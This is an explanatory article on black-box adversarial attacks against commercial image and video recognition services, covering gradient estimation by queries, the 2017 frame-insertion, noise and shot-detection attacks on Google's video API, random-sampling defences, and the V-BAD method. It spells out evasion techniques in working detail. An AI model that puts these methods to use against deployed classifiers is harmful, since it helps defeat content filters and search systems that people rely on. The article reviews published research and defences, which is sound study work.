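# Black-box adversarial attacks on video, speech and text services, targeted and non-targeted

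## What a black-box attack is, and what targeted and non-targeted mean

An adversarial attack on a machine learning system is a deliberate change to an input that makes the system give a wrong answer, often without a person noticing anything odd about the input. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea from 2004 work on spam filters to 2013, when two research groups independently found an effective way to compute such changes for neural networks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes this taxonomy to give the field a common vocabulary. It classes these attacks as "evasion", in which the attacker changes only the input and not the finished model.

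The methods of 2013 relied on the model's gradient, a list with one entry for every number in the input. Each entry is the rate at which the model's output would change if that number rose slightly. A white-box attack is one in which the attacker has full access to the model, including the gradient. A black-box attacker knows nothing about the model's parameters, architecture or training data and has to work from the system's answers, or without them. Attacks that use partial knowledge are called "gray-box". Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical kind, because the attacker needs only the interface that every customer uses.

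### What a customer of a cloud service can see

A cloud machine learning service is a model that a company runs on its own computers and rents out by use. The customer's program sends an image, a recording, a video or a piece of text through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format for requests and answers, and gets back labels, a transcript or a score. An input and its answer make up one query. According to Google Cloud's *Analyze videos for labels*, the Cloud Video Intelligence API returns labels such as "train", "transportation" and "railroad crossing" for a video of a train at a crossing, with the times at which they apply.

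Customers pay per call or per minute. Google Cloud's *Video Intelligence API pricing* lists label detection in stored video at ten cents a minute after the first 1,000 minutes each month, which are free. *HAPI* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2022) covers other kinds of input, with prices and 1.7 million answers from commercial services. In 2022, 10,000 queries to Google cost $15 for image labelling, $60 for speech recognition and $2.50 for judging the sentiment of a text. Most black-box attacks gather their information query by query, so the attacker has to budget for these prices.

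Customers cannot see the model itself. In Google's video service, they can choose the label model only by the names "builtin/stable" and "builtin/latest", according to Google Cloud's *Package google.cloud.videointelligence.v1*. The model behind a name can change. Chen and colleagues sent the same test data to commercial services in different years between 2020 and 2022 and found that performance had shifted in more than 60% of 63 combinations of service and dataset. A service's answers can change much more than its accuracy does. On a set of spoken digits, IBM's speech service gained 4% in accuracy between 2020 and 2021, while 20.6% of its answers changed.

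Providers sometimes announce these changes in advance. Google Cloud's *Vision release notes*, the log for Google's image service, list a new label model in June 2017 with no sign of advance warning, but customers could try the October 2020 replacement for 30 days and the August 2024 replacement for 90 days before each became the default. Even with notice, an input tuned to one model's mistakes may have no effect on its successor, so a published attack on a live service is evidence about that service only at the time of the test. Google also deprecated the entire video service on September 14, 2026 and will shut it down a year later, according to Google Cloud's *Video Intelligence API Deprecations*, which directs customers to the Gemini models.

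### The two goals

The classifier is f, the original input is x and its true label is y. The attacker wants a changed input x′ that differs from x by no more than the perturbation limit ε set in the attack's definition.

- Non-targeted attack: find x′ such that f(x′) ≠ y and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.
- Targeted attack: choose a label y* other than y, then find x′ such that f(x′) = y* and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The double bars denote a distance. Many image attacks measure this as the largest change to any single number in the input. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, ε = 0.05 lets each pixel value change by at most a twentieth of the full range. Researchers also call non-targeted attacks "untargeted" or "misclassification" attacks.

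Suppose a video shows tigers in a zoo and the correct label is "animal". A non-targeted attack succeeds if the service returns any wrong label, such as "plant" or "furniture". A targeted attack with the target "car" succeeds only if the service returns "car", so it fails if the service returns "plant", even though that label is also wrong. Every targeted success therefore also meets the non-targeted goal, but the reverse is rarely true. *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) describes the targeted goal as strictly harder. It also usually takes more effort.

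The definitions assume one label per input, but commercial services often return a list, so researchers have to decide what counts as wrong. Ilyas and colleagues did not want to count a change from "tabby cat" to "persian cat" as a success, so their non-targeted attack on a photograph of a rifle succeeded only if the service dropped every label close in meaning to "gun". A looser rule would make the same attack look easier, which matters when comparing success rates (the share of attempts that reach their goal within the stated limits) from different papers.

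### Levels of access

Black-box attacks differ in how much of the system's output the attacker sees. With score-based access, the attacker sees labels with confidence scores, and can tell whether a small change helped even when the top label stays the same. With decision-only access, the attacker sees only the final label or transcript, so most small changes appear to have no effect. In a zero-query attack, the attacker prepares the input without querying the system.

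Real services can fall between these levels. Google's image service returned scores for only a few labels, which varied from image to image, and there was no public list of the rest. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) calls this the partial-information setting. It is a problem for targeted attacks because the attacker has no score to increase if the service doesn't return the target label.

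### Transfer from a surrogate model

An attacker who lacks the real system's gradient can obtain or train a surrogate model, use white-box methods to compute an adversarial input for it, and submit that input to the real system. The attack transfers if the real system makes the same mistake as the surrogate. Vassilev and colleagues cite several studies in which separately trained models learned intersecting boundaries between their labels, which would explain why shared mistakes are common.

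An attacker can train a surrogate on the real system's answers to a batch of inputs, as Papernot and colleagues did in non-targeted attacks on models hosted by Google and Amazon. Those models were trained on small datasets that the researchers had uploaded, so the result does not generalize well to services that Google trains on its own data. The attacker can instead use models trained on public data, which requires no queries. Liu and colleagues attacked Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service, with inputs computed on several such models at once. Ilyas and colleagues report that only 18% of the targeted inputs transferred. A change that fools the surrogate may not fool the service, especially when the attacker needs it to return one particular label.

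### Estimating the gradient from queries

The other basic method estimates the gradient from the model's output scores. In its simplest form, the attacker nudges one number of the input up, then down, compares the two scores, and repeats this for every number. This is impractical for images, because a 299 by 299 pixel picture with three colour values per pixel would take 536,406 queries for a single gradient, and an attack needs many gradients.

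Natural evolution strategies (NES), a general optimisation technique, gives a rough estimate from far fewer queries by nudging all the numbers at once in random directions. Let F(x) be the score that the service gives the target label. The attacker draws m random directions u₁ to uₘ, sends two queries for each, at x + σuᵢ and x − σuᵢ, where σ is a small step, and computes

g = (1/m) · Σ [(F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)) / 2σ] · uᵢ

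Each direction gets a weight equal to the slope of the score along it, and g is the average of the weighted directions.

Suppose an input x consists of two numbers, (0.5, 0.5), and the target label scores 0.20. The attacker doesn't know the true gradient, which is (0.6, −0.2), so increasing the first number raises the score and increasing the second lowers it. We set σ to 0.1.

1. The first random direction is (1, 1). Queries at (0.6, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.4) return 0.24 and 0.16. The slope is 0.08 / 0.2 = 0.4.
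2. The second is (0.5, −1). Queries at (0.55, 0.4) and (0.45, 0.6) return 0.25 and 0.15, a slope of 0.5.
3. The weighted average is [0.4 · (1, 1) + 0.5 · (0.5, −1)] / 2 = (0.325, −0.05).

The estimate has the wrong length and gives too much weight to the first number, but both signs are right, and the image attacks use only the signs. The attacker raises the first number by 0.01 and lowers the second by 0.01, which raises the score from 0.20 to 0.208. The attacker then repeats the cycle from the new point. If a step would move any number more than ε from its original value, the attacker clips it back to that limit. A non-targeted attack can use the same loop to lower the true label's score.

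With two numbers, this saves no queries, since measuring each one separately would also take four. It does save queries when there are many numbers. Random directions in a space of many dimensions are almost perpendicular to one another, so each pair of queries adds new information, and even a partial estimate of the gradient is enough to climb. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 noisy copies of the image per estimate.

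They tested the method on their own copy of Inception v3, a standard image classifier with 1,000 labels, and withheld parts of its output to imitate different levels of access. Every attack had a randomly chosen target and a limit of ε = 0.05. With all scores visible, 99.2% of 1,000 attacks succeeded, with a median of 11,550 queries. With only the top label and its score visible, 93.6% succeeded, with a median of 49,624. With the label alone, 90% of 100 attacks succeeded, but the median rose to 2.7 million queries, because the attacker had to approximate the score by repeatedly adding random noise to each image and counting how often the classifier still returned the target label. At Google's image-labelling price of $15 per 10,000 queries, those medians would come to about $17, $74 and $4,050 per image, so withholding all the scores made an attack more than two hundred times as expensive,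 though most attacks still succeeded.

Later methods need fewer queries. In *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) pick a direction at random from a fixed set of perpendicular ones and add or subtract it, guided by the score, instead of estimating the gradient. The method works for both targeted and non-targeted attacks, and they also tried it on Google's image service. Vassilev and colleagues say recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

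### The attack on Google's image service

Ilyas and colleagues introduced NES to black-box attacks in December 2017 and used it for what they describe as the first targeted attack on the Google Cloud Vision API, an image-labelling service. Their 2018 paper replaced the December 2017 version.

The photograph showed skiers, the service labelled it "skiing" and "ski", and the chosen target was "dog". Because "dog" was not among the labels returned, the attack started from a photograph of a dog, which the service labelled correctly. It then alternated between two steps. The first blended in a little more of the skiing photograph, only as far as "dog" stayed in the list of labels, and the second used NES to raise the score for "dog" again. The final image looked like the skiers, with no pixel value differing from the original by more than a tenth of the range, and the service returned "dog" at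 91%. It also returned "snow" at 84% and "winter" at 67%, both correct, so the attack met the targeted definition even though some correct labels remained.

The evidence is one image for the targeted attack and one, the rifle, for the non-targeted attack. These images show that both attacks were possible, but they don't give a success rate for the live service. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) estimates that the skiers took about 170 gradient steps and 20,000 queries, which would cost a moderate $30 at the price above.

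### Video, sound and text

A ten-second video at 25 frames a second, with frames the size of those test images, holds about 67 million values, compared with 268,000 for one image. Video queries also cost more. At Google's current list price, 20,000 queries with a one-minute clip would cost about $1,900. But a service may analyze very little of the video. Google Cloud states that its frame-level labels come from one frame per second, so changing any of the other 24 frames cannot affect those labels. The attacker therefore also has to choose which frames to alter. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish sparse attacks, which alter a few frames, from dense attacks, which alter all of them.

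A faint perturbation in a recording can vanish before it reaches the recogniser, because the recording may go through compression, resampling or noise reduction, or through a loudspeaker and a microphone. An experiment with images gives some idea of how many more queries a sturdier perturbation might take. When Ilyas and colleagues required their adversarial images to keep working under rotations of up to 30 degrees, the mean number of queries rose from 24,780 to 3.78 million, even though they doubled the perturbation limit (they tried only ten images). Speech recognition also returns a sentence rather than a label from a list, so one wrong word can be enough for a non-targeted attacker, whereas a targeted one may need every word of a chosen phrase.

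The NES loop relies on small changes to the input, which text doesn't allow. A pixel can become 1% brighter, but a letter or word either changes or stays the same. Attackers instead search through discrete edits such as misspellings and synonyms. The perturbation limit becomes a number of edits or a requirement that the meaning stay the same, and that requirement is much harder to check than a distance between pixel values. Using instructions to persuade a chatbot to ignore its restrictions is a different kind of attack, which Vassilev and colleagues class separately as direct prompting.

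## Google's Cloud Video Intelligence API in 2017

Google announced the Cloud Video Intelligence API in March 2017 and opened a demonstration website where anyone could submit a video. That same month, Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Cloud Video Intelligence API Built for Summarizing Videos*, showed that inserting one picture into a video every two seconds could replace all the labels the service gave it. The same University of Washington team had recently shown that misspellings could defeat Perspective, Google's toxicity scorer. The March tests did not show why the pictures had to go in certain places. Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017) explained this in *Attacking Automatic Video Analysis Algorithms*, published in August and based on tests from April, which also presented several new attacks.

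### What the service returned

The service returned video labels, shot labels and shot changes. Video labels describe the whole video, while shot labels describe each shot, which is a continuous piece of filming by one camera. Shot changes are the moments when one shot ends and the next begins. For "Animals", one of Google's sample videos, the video labels were "Animal", "Wildlife", "Zoo", "Terrestrial animal", "Nature", "Tourism" and "Tourist destination", all of which fit.

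Google offered the service as a way to search a video archive like a collection of text documents. An attacker who controls the labels could make a video appear in unrelated searches or keep it out of relevant ones. Hosseini and colleagues also considered surveillance footage, where a search might miss an important event, and platforms that screen uploads for illegal content.

A service of this kind labels a video by decoding the compressed file into frames, sampling some of them and running a neural network on the sample. Sampling reduces the computation needed. Li and Wang (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Frame Sampling with Bounded Irregularities*, report that running ResNet101, a widely used image classifier, on one small frame takes 7.6 billion arithmetic operations. One minute of video at 25 frames a second has 1,500 frames, so sampling one frame per second cuts the computation to a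 twenty-fifth.

An attacker can exploit either the network or the sampling. Attacking the network requires a faint perturbation that survives video compression, which tends to remove fine detail. An attacker who exploits the sampling only needs to know which frames the service picks. They can then put any pictures in those positions, and the network will label the pictures correctly.

### Finding the sampled frames

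Hosseini and colleagues first checked whether the service picked its frames at random. They submitted the same video several times and got identical labels, confidence scores and shot changes. Random sampling would probably have produced at least small differences in the scores, so they concluded that the system was deterministic.

They then made a one-minute video in which every frame was the same picture of a building, and compared it with versions in which a picture of a car replaced one frame in every second:

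- With no car, the service returned ten labels, all related to buildings, such as "Facade" and "Courthouse".
- With the car in the first frame of every second, it returned fourteen labels, all related to cars, such as "Audi" and "Bumper".
- With the car in the second frame of every second, it returned the same ten building labels as before, in a slightly different order.
- With the car in the third frame or any later one, it again returned only building labels.

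Each altered version contained the same number of car frames, so their position must explain the result. The labels depended only on the first frame of every second. Hosseini and colleagues repeated the test on videos that differed in content, length, frame rate, quality and compression format, and found the same pattern.

The shot labels followed the rule too. The service detected 60 shots in each altered video because every car frame differed sharply from its neighbours. All 60 shots had car labels when the car was in the first frame of each second, and building labels otherwise. So the service must have checked for shot changes in frames that it skipped when choosing labels.

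At 25 frames a second, the experiment takes 26 one-minute queries, one for the original and one for each position. These would cost $2.60 at Google's list price, unless the free monthly minutes covered them. The rule applied to every other video, so an attacker who knew it needed no further queries. By comparison, the image attack that got a picture of skiers labeled as a dog took about 20,000 queries for that one picture.

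### The targeted attack: replacing the sampled frames

In March, Hosseini and colleagues took three of Google's sample videos and inserted a picture of a car, a building, a plate of food or a laptop into each. The picture appeared once every two seconds, or one frame in 50 at 25 frames a second. For the August paper, they repeated the twelve combinations with the picture appearing every second, or one frame in 25. In all 24 cases, the label with the highest confidence matched the inserted picture.

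| Inserted picture | Top label, one picture every two seconds | Top label, one picture every second |
|---|---|---|
| Car | Audi (98%) | Audi (98%) |
| Building | Building (89%) or Classical architecture (95%) | Building (97%) or Classical architecture (95%) |
| Plate of food | Pasta or Noodle (99%) | Pasta or Noodle (99%) |
| Laptop | Laptop (91%) | Laptop (98%) |

The other labels also described the inserted picture, and none described the original video. This attack succeeded more completely than the one on the skiers, where "snow" and "winter" stayed in the list. But the attacker could choose only the subject, not the exact label. The service labelled the same plate of food "Pasta" in two videos and "Noodle" in the third. This is slightly odd for the videos with a picture inserted every second, because a service that read only those frames should have given all three the same label. Compression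 may explain the difference, since it would have changed the picture slightly differently in each file.

With a picture inserted every two seconds, half of the sampled frames still showed the original video, but the service returned no labels for them. Neither paper explains why. The service may have averaged its scores over the sampled frames, as some published video classifiers do. Thirty copies of one picture would then all add to the same few labels, while thirty different scenes would spread their scores over many. When Hosseini and colleagues inserted the picture less often, some videos received a mixture of labels for the picture and labels for the original video. Changing every shot label required inserting the picture every second.

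Hosseini and colleagues also tried to make the inserted frames harder to see. Instead of replacing a sampled frame, they blended it with the attacker's picture:

new frame = 0.75 · original frame + 0.25 · inserted picture

If a pixel has a brightness of 200 in the original and 40 in the picture, the new value is 160. The result looks like the original frame with a faint image of a car over it, yet the service returned only labels for the car. On a scale from 0 to 255, this blend can change a value by as much as 64, a quarter of the range. That is more than the twentieth or tenth allowed in the image attacks, but few frames are altered, and each is on screen for only a 25th of a second.

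The inserted frames can show different pictures. An attacker could replace the first frame of every second of a video with the corresponding frame from another video. The API would then give both videos the same labels, even though 24 of every 25 frames differed.

### The non-targeted attack: adding noise

In the non-targeted attack, Hosseini and colleagues added impulse noise, also known as salt-and-pepper noise, to the first frame of every second of video. Impulse noise sets a random selection of values to either 0 or 255. A density of 5% was enough to make the service return what they describe as entirely irrelevant labels. Their frames measured 300 by 500 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, so 5% comes to about 22,500 of 450,000 values. Of the kinds of noise they tried, impulse noise needed the smallest change.

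They call the noise hardly noticeable, but by the measure they use themselves it is fairly strong. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares an altered image with the original:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

MSE is the mean squared change per value, and a higher PSNR means a smaller change. Hosseini and colleagues give 20 decibels as the usual minimum for an acceptable noisy image. Impulse noise moves a mid-grey value by about 127.5, and the mean squared change is larger for lighter or darker values. At 5% density, the MSE is therefore at least 0.05 · 127.5², or about 813, which gives a PSNR of about 19 decibels at best, just under the minimum. They defend this noise level on the grounds that only one frame in 25 carries the noise, and they allow heavier noise at that rate.

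Both attacks relied on the same knowledge of the sampling rule, so the targeted attack took no more queries than the non-targeted one. The non-targeted attacker did not have to choose a picture and left no recognisable foreign object in the video. However, the evidence for the non-targeted attack, which used noise, is weaker. The August paper shows one noisy frame and does not report the labels the API returned or the number of videos.

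According to a footnote in the same paper, the service withstood videos made up of ordinary adversarial examples, which are computed from a network's gradient. The footnote omits how the researchers computed them, which surrogate model they used and how many they tried. Hosseini and colleagues had expected compression to filter out such faint perturbations, and it may have done so. But the perturbations might also have failed to transfer from the surrogate to Google's model, as most targeted ones did in the early image experiments. Impulse noise survived the same compression, probably because its values are so extreme.

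### Removing and creating shot changes

Inserting images did not work against shot detection, because each inserted image created new shot changes instead of the pattern an attacker might want. Hosseini and colleagues noticed that different shot detectors usually find similar changes, so they wrote a simple detector as a surrogate model, attacked it, and sent the altered videos to Google's API.

Their detector works on grey versions of the frames. The histogram of a frame counts how many pixels have each grey value. If Hₜ(g) is the number of pixels with grey value g in frame t, the difference from the previous frame is

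vₜ = Σ |Hₜ(g) − Hₜ₋₁(g)|

where the sum runs over all grey values. Suppose 20,000 pixels go from a grey value of 90 to 200 while the rest stay the same. The count at 90 falls by 20,000 and the count at 200 rises by 20,000, so v is 40,000. The detector reports a shot change wherever v reaches a peak above 30,000, a threshold the researchers chose by looking at plots from several videos. In frames of 300 by 500 pixels, that corresponds to a tenth of the pixels changing their grey value in this way. The detector also discards shots shorter than ten frames. On the three sample videos, its shot changes mostly lined up with Google's.

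To remove a shot change, the researchers turned a sudden cut into a gradual one. They averaged the last frame before the cut with its neighbours on both sides, and did the same with the first frame after it. If v was still above the threshold, they widened the average by another frame on each side and tried again. With five neighbours on each side, each new frame is an average of eleven frames, ten of which are the same for both, so the two look almost identical. Once their own detector found no shot changes in a video, they submitted it to Google. The service returned a single shot for each of the three sample videos.

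An even smaller alteration was enough to create a false shot change. In a one-minute video of a still picture, raising every pixel value in a single frame by 10, about 4% of the range, made the service report a shot change at that frame. To a person, the altered frame looks almost identical to the original, but every pixel has moved ten places along the histogram, which greatly changes the counts in a picture with large areas of even colour.

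These are targeted attacks, since the researchers chose the shot pattern in advance. Hosseini and colleagues say that an attacker could combine the two methods to produce any shot pattern. That seems plausible, but they report only removing every shot change from three videos and adding one to a still picture. The attacks also transferred from surrogate to service much better than the early targeted attacks on image labels did. Both detectors appear to have reacted to the same simple quantity, while two image classifiers can reach the same label in quite different ways.

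In the experiments, the API detected 60 evenly spaced shots a minute in a still video with a picture inserted every second. Few real videos would show this pattern, so a provider could have used it to spot image insertion.

### Random sampling as a defence

Hosseini and colleagues recommend that the service pick its frames at random and keep the rate at one per second. At 25 frames a second with one inserted frame in each, every sampled frame has a 1 in 25 chance of being the attacker's. A one-minute video yields 60 sampled frames, so

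- the expected number of inserted frames in the sample is 60 / 25 = 2.4
- the probability of at least one is 1 − (24/25)⁶⁰ ≈ 91%.

The defence therefore makes the attacker's picture a small minority of the sample, though it doesn't keep it out entirely. Inserted frames would make up more than a tenth of the sample (six frames) only about 1% of the time, whereas they made up at least half in the March attack. An appendix to the August paper shows that sampling more frames per second would not change their share, because the service would pick up proportionally more of both the inserted and the original frames.

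The researchers couldn't change Google's sampling, so they tested random sampling indirectly. Randomly sampling a video with frames inserted at fixed positions gives the same mixture, on average, as sampling at fixed positions from a video with frames inserted at random. They therefore replaced two randomly chosen frames in every second of video with the attacker's picture and submitted the result. About 8% of the sampled frames, or 4.8 a minute, would have been inserted frames. The service returned mostly the same labels as for the original video, and none related to the inserted picture.

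This is good evidence that random sampling works against the attack as they designed it, although they don't say how many videos they tested. An attacker could respond by inserting more frames. But if half of the sample still has to show the inserted picture, as in the March attack, about half of the video's frames would have to show it too, and viewers would notice. Random sampling is a less reassuring defense against changes spread over every frame, because every sampled frame would be altered. Hosseini and colleagues argue that light noise on every frame would be very disturbing to watch after compression, but they didn't test random sampling against noise.

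For shot detection, the researchers suggest comparing randomly sampled frames instead of neighbouring ones, at a higher rate of perhaps ten frames a second to avoid missing short shots. A single brightened frame would then often fall outside the sample. They did not test this, and they acknowledge that a lower sampling rate makes the detector harder to trick but more likely to miss real shots.

Others took up the idea of random sampling. In September, Lee (2017) described a version in *Non-deterministic video frame sampling to thwart frame insertion attacks*, a defensive publication, which keeps others from patenting an idea. Li, who worked at Google's AI division, and Wang, of the University of California, Berkeley, looked more closely at the drawbacks. If a service picks one frame at random from every second, the gap between two samples can be anything from almost nothing to almost two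 seconds, which can be a problem for software that infers motion from neighbouring samples or matches frames to a soundtrack. If the service instead samples exactly one second apart from a random starting point, an attacker can guess that point within a few tries and then knows the position of every sample.

Li and Wang propose a compromise called "jittering with reflection". The first sample falls at a random point in the first second. Each later sample comes one second after the previous one, plus or minus a small random shift. If the shift would carry a sample outside its own one-second interval, the algorithm reflects it across the boundary, back into the interval. For example, if the first sample is at 0.95 seconds and the shift is +0.08, the next sample would fall at 2.03 seconds. That is 0.03 past the boundary at 2 seconds, so the algorithm moves it to 1.97.

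They prove that every moment in the video is equally likely to be sampled and that one sample soon becomes useless for predicting later ones. They illustrate the second point with a simplified version in which the sampler chooses between two positions and switches with probability α at each step. The correlation between two samples m steps apart is then (1 − 2α)ᵐ. With α = 0.1, this falls to about 0.11 after ten steps. It follows that the chance of the sampler missing a recurring set of frames entirely shrinks exponentially as the video gets longer.

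Li and Wang measured the loss of accuracy by applying the two-position version to a classifier for YouTube-8M, a public dataset of about 6 million videos with 3,862 possible labels. Accuracy fell slightly as they increased the irregularity. They did not run an insertion attack against the classifier, so only the proof supports the security claim. They say their method doesn't address small perturbations of the pixels.

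### How strong the evidence is

The sampling rule is the best-supported result. The service gave the same answer every time, so one comparison between the first and second frame is stronger evidence than it would be in a system with random variation, and the researchers tested every position. The evidence for the attacks is weaker. The two papers name three sample videos and say that the attack was "consistently successful" on several others, but they give no count, list or success rate. The researchers ran all the tests through the interface of a demonstration website in March and April 2017. Motherboard, a technology news site, reported at the time that the service was still in private beta.

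Neither paper measured what viewers notice. Hosseini and colleagues argue from research on vision that people need about 50 milliseconds to take in a picture, while a frame at 25 frames a second lasts 40 milliseconds. But they also cite a 2014 study by Potter and colleagues with a title that refers to detecting meaning at 13 milliseconds per picture. Even a viewer who couldn't name the picture might see a flicker every second. The University of Washington called the change "hardly visible", and Quartz's *Artificial intelligence used by Google to scan videos could easily be tricked* called it "only slightly noticeable". The researchers' basic requirement is weaker than either description: a person must still be able to follow the original video. An inserted frame meets that easily. Finding out whether a moderator or an ordinary viewer would suspect something would have taken an experiment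 with viewers.

Both papers also warn that an attacker could get illegal material past a filter by inserting harmless pictures, but neither tested this. The service had no detector for explicit content until June 2017, according to Google Cloud's *Video Intelligence release notes*, and the sample videos were about subjects such as zoo animals and the primatologist Jane Goodall. Quartz first reported that YouTube used the same algorithms, then corrected this to say that YouTube had a separate set. Marketing Dive, a trade publication, wrote that no Google product was using the API. The attack may have worked on other systems that sampled at fixed intervals, but the papers tested only this one.

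It is debatable whether an inserted picture is an adversarial example. The service as a whole mislabelled a video that people would still say is about animals, so the attack fits the usual definition of evasion. But the neural network made no mistake, because the frames it labelled as a car did show a car. Hosseini and colleagues associate adversarial examples with changes that leave the sampled frames looking like the original to a person. By that standard, the noise attack produces adversarial examples, but plain insertion, which they prefer because it works with any network, does not. Blending falls in between, since a person would see mostly the original frame with a faint car.

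This distinction affects the choice of defence. A more accurate network would label the inserted car just as confidently, so the provider has to fix the sampling. Random sampling, however, does not make the network less sensitive to noise. The distinction also affects which attack gets credit for being first. V-BAD, a later method that attacks video models through repeated queries, was presented as the first black-box video attack framework, a claim that is easier to accept if inserting pictures doesn't count as such an attack.

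Later work combined the two approaches. *Appending Adversarial Frames for Universal Video Attack* (2019) describes a method that adds frames to a video and then computes a perturbation for those frames. The added frames move the video closer to the boundary between two labels, and the perturbation moves it across, in one example to the label "Surfing". The tests used six video classifiers from the research literature and two public datasets.

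### The service after the attacks

Google did not respond to requests for comment from Quartz or, before publication, from Motherboard. The closest thing to a confirmation came three years later, when Li and Wang wrote that the "original service" processed only the first frame of every second to save on computing. They credit Hosseini and colleagues with discovering the weakness. They don't name the service, but the description and the citation leave little doubt that it is Google's. The word "original" suggests that Google had changed the sampling by 2020, but they don't say when or how. Although Li worked at Google, they may have taken the description from the 2017 papers.

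The model had started to change before the August paper came out. Google Cloud dates the public beta to May 18, 2017, a month after the last tests. Ramanathan (2017), a product manager at Google, announced the beta in *Cloud Machine Learning Perception services updates* and mentioned changes to the label model. He said the changes were meant to improve accuracy and did not mention the attack. The service left beta at the end of November.

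A larger change followed in June 2018, when Google introduced a label model that also used the soundtrack. In 2017, Hosseini and colleagues had found that the service gave the same answers whatever the audio, and warned that an attacker could hide offensive sound behind harmless pictures. The new model fixed at least part of this weakness, and Google planned to retire the old one after 90 days. It also gave attackers another obstacle, because a video with pictures of a car could still have a soundtrack full of animal noises, and the model now used both. The weight it gave to sound is not public.

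In September 2020, Google adjusted its shot detection settings to reduce false shot changes "under certain scenarios", which it did not specify. In October 2021, it announced a new shot detection model, which became the default after 30 days. A single brightened frame may or may not have the same effect on that model.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the 2017 tests on any of these later versions. For frame-level labels, Google Cloud doesn't say which frame it takes from each second or whether it chooses at random. The same page gives no sampling rate for shot and whole-video labels, which Hosseini and colleagues attacked. Until the service shuts down in 2027, an outsider could settle the question by repeating the tests with the building and the car. Google Cloud still charges its 2017 starting prices, with shot detection at half the price of labels. The Gemini models that will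 replace the service are video-language models, which also work from a sample of frames.

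## Video recognition models attacked by repeated queries

The attack on Google's video service worked because Hosseini and colleagues found out which frames the service read. An attacker who cannot exploit frame sampling has to fool the neural network itself. The obvious way is to apply NES, the gradient estimation method from the image attacks, to whole clips. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2019) developed V-BAD, which builds on NES, and several other groups have since tried to reduce the number of queries. All of these groups tested their attacks on local models, and none attacked a live service.

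### Why measuring every pixel is impractical

Video models commonly read frames of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. At that size, a 32-frame clip contains

32 · 224 · 224 · 3 = 4,816,896 numbers.

Measuring the gradient one component at a time takes two queries per component, or about 9.6 million queries for a single gradient. An attack needs a new gradient at every step, but Jiang and colleagues allowed only 300,000 queries for an entire attack.

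NES needs far fewer queries than estimating the gradient one pixel value at a time, but a video can have millions of pixel values, so a few dozen random directions cover very little of the space. V-BAD uses image models to choose better directions.

### How V-BAD works

The attacker sees only the top label and its score. Each round of the attack has four steps:

1. **Tentative perturbation.** The attacker runs every frame through three public image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. These serve as surrogate models, and their gradients show which values to raise and which to lower in order to disturb their internal features. The attacker keeps only the signs, so the tentative perturbation is a long list of +1s and −1s. This step takes no queries.
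2. **Patches.** The attacker divides each frame into an 8 by 8 grid. A 32-frame clip then has 2,048 patches.
3. **Weights.** NES estimates one weight per patch. The attacker draws 24 random sets of 2,048 weights, multiplies the patches of the tentative perturbation by them, and queries the video model with the result first added to the clip and then subtracted from it. This takes 48 queries.
4. **Projected gradient step.** The attacker multiplies each patch by its estimated weight, moves every value in the clip a small distance in the direction of the resulting sign, and clips any value that exceeds the perturbation limit. ("Projected" refers to this clipping.)

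Since the last step uses only signs, the weights come down to one decision per patch: follow the tentative perturbation or reverse it.

The patches also have a geometric interpretation. Let g be the true gradient, and let uₘ be the m-th patch of the tentative perturbation, scaled to length 1 and set to zero outside the patch. The slope of the score along uₘ is the product uₘ · g, and this is what NES estimates. With perfect estimates, the attacker would obtain

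ĝ = Σ (uₘ · g) uₘ

The patches don't overlap, so the uₘ are perpendicular to one another, and ĝ is the projection of g onto the smaller space they span. This makes ĝ the closest approximation to g that the attacker can build by scaling patches.

Suppose a clip has four numbers, split into two patches of two. Its gradient is (3, 1, −2, −4), and the image classifiers give the signs (+1, +1, +1, −1).

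- The first patch is u₁ = (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2. The slope along it is (3 + 1)/√2 ≈ 2.83, which contributes (2, 2, 0, 0).
- The second is u₂ = (0, 0, 1, −1)/√2. The slope is (−2 + 4)/√2 ≈ 1.41, which contributes (0, 0, 1, −1).

The projection is (2, 2, 1, −1). Three of its four signs match the true gradient, and the attacker measured two slopes instead of four. The third sign is wrong because the attacker can only keep or reverse a whole patch. For a real clip, V-BAD reduces the number of slopes from 4.8 million to 2,048.

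### How the goal changes the algorithm

A non-targeted attack starts from the original video. The perturbation limit stays at 0.05, and the attacker lowers the true label's score until another label scores highest. To compute the tentative perturbation, the attacker pushes each frame's features in the image classifiers toward random noise.

A targeted attack starts instead from a different video that already has the target label and works back toward the original, as the image attack did with the dog and the skiers. In V-BAD, this works as follows:

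1. Set the limit ε to 1, the full brightness range, so that any video at all lies within it.
2. Take a gradient step that raises the target label's score, then clip the video to a slightly smaller limit, ε − Δε, around the original.
3. If the target label is still on top, keep the new video and the smaller limit. If not, try the same step with the old limit.
4. Repeat until ε has shrunk to 0.05.

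The attacker halves Δε after 100 failed attempts to shrink the limit, and halves the step size if more than half of the attempts lose the target label. The attacker creates the tentative perturbation by pushing the frames' features toward those of a video from the target class.

Targeted attacks also need smaller search steps in their NES queries. Jiang and colleagues set the step σ to 10⁻³ for non-targeted attacks but 10⁻⁶ for targeted ones, because a larger step could move the target label out of first place and hide its score from the attacker.

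### What the attacks cost

Jiang and colleagues attacked two kinds of model, I3D and CNN+LSTM. I3D applies filters that span several frames at once, so it processes motion directly. CNN+LSTM uses an image network to extract features from each frame and a recurrent network to combine them across time. The test videos came from three public datasets of human actions, UCF-101, HMDB-51 and Kinetics-400. The number in each name is the dataset's number of action categories. They picked one correctly classified video from each category and, for the targeted attack, assigned it a random target label. Clips were 32 frames long for the first two datasets and 64 frames long for Kinetics-400.

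| Model | Dataset | Targeted: average queries (success rate) | Non-targeted: average queries (success rate) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | UCF-101 | 60,687 (98.0%) | 3,642 (100%) | 17 |
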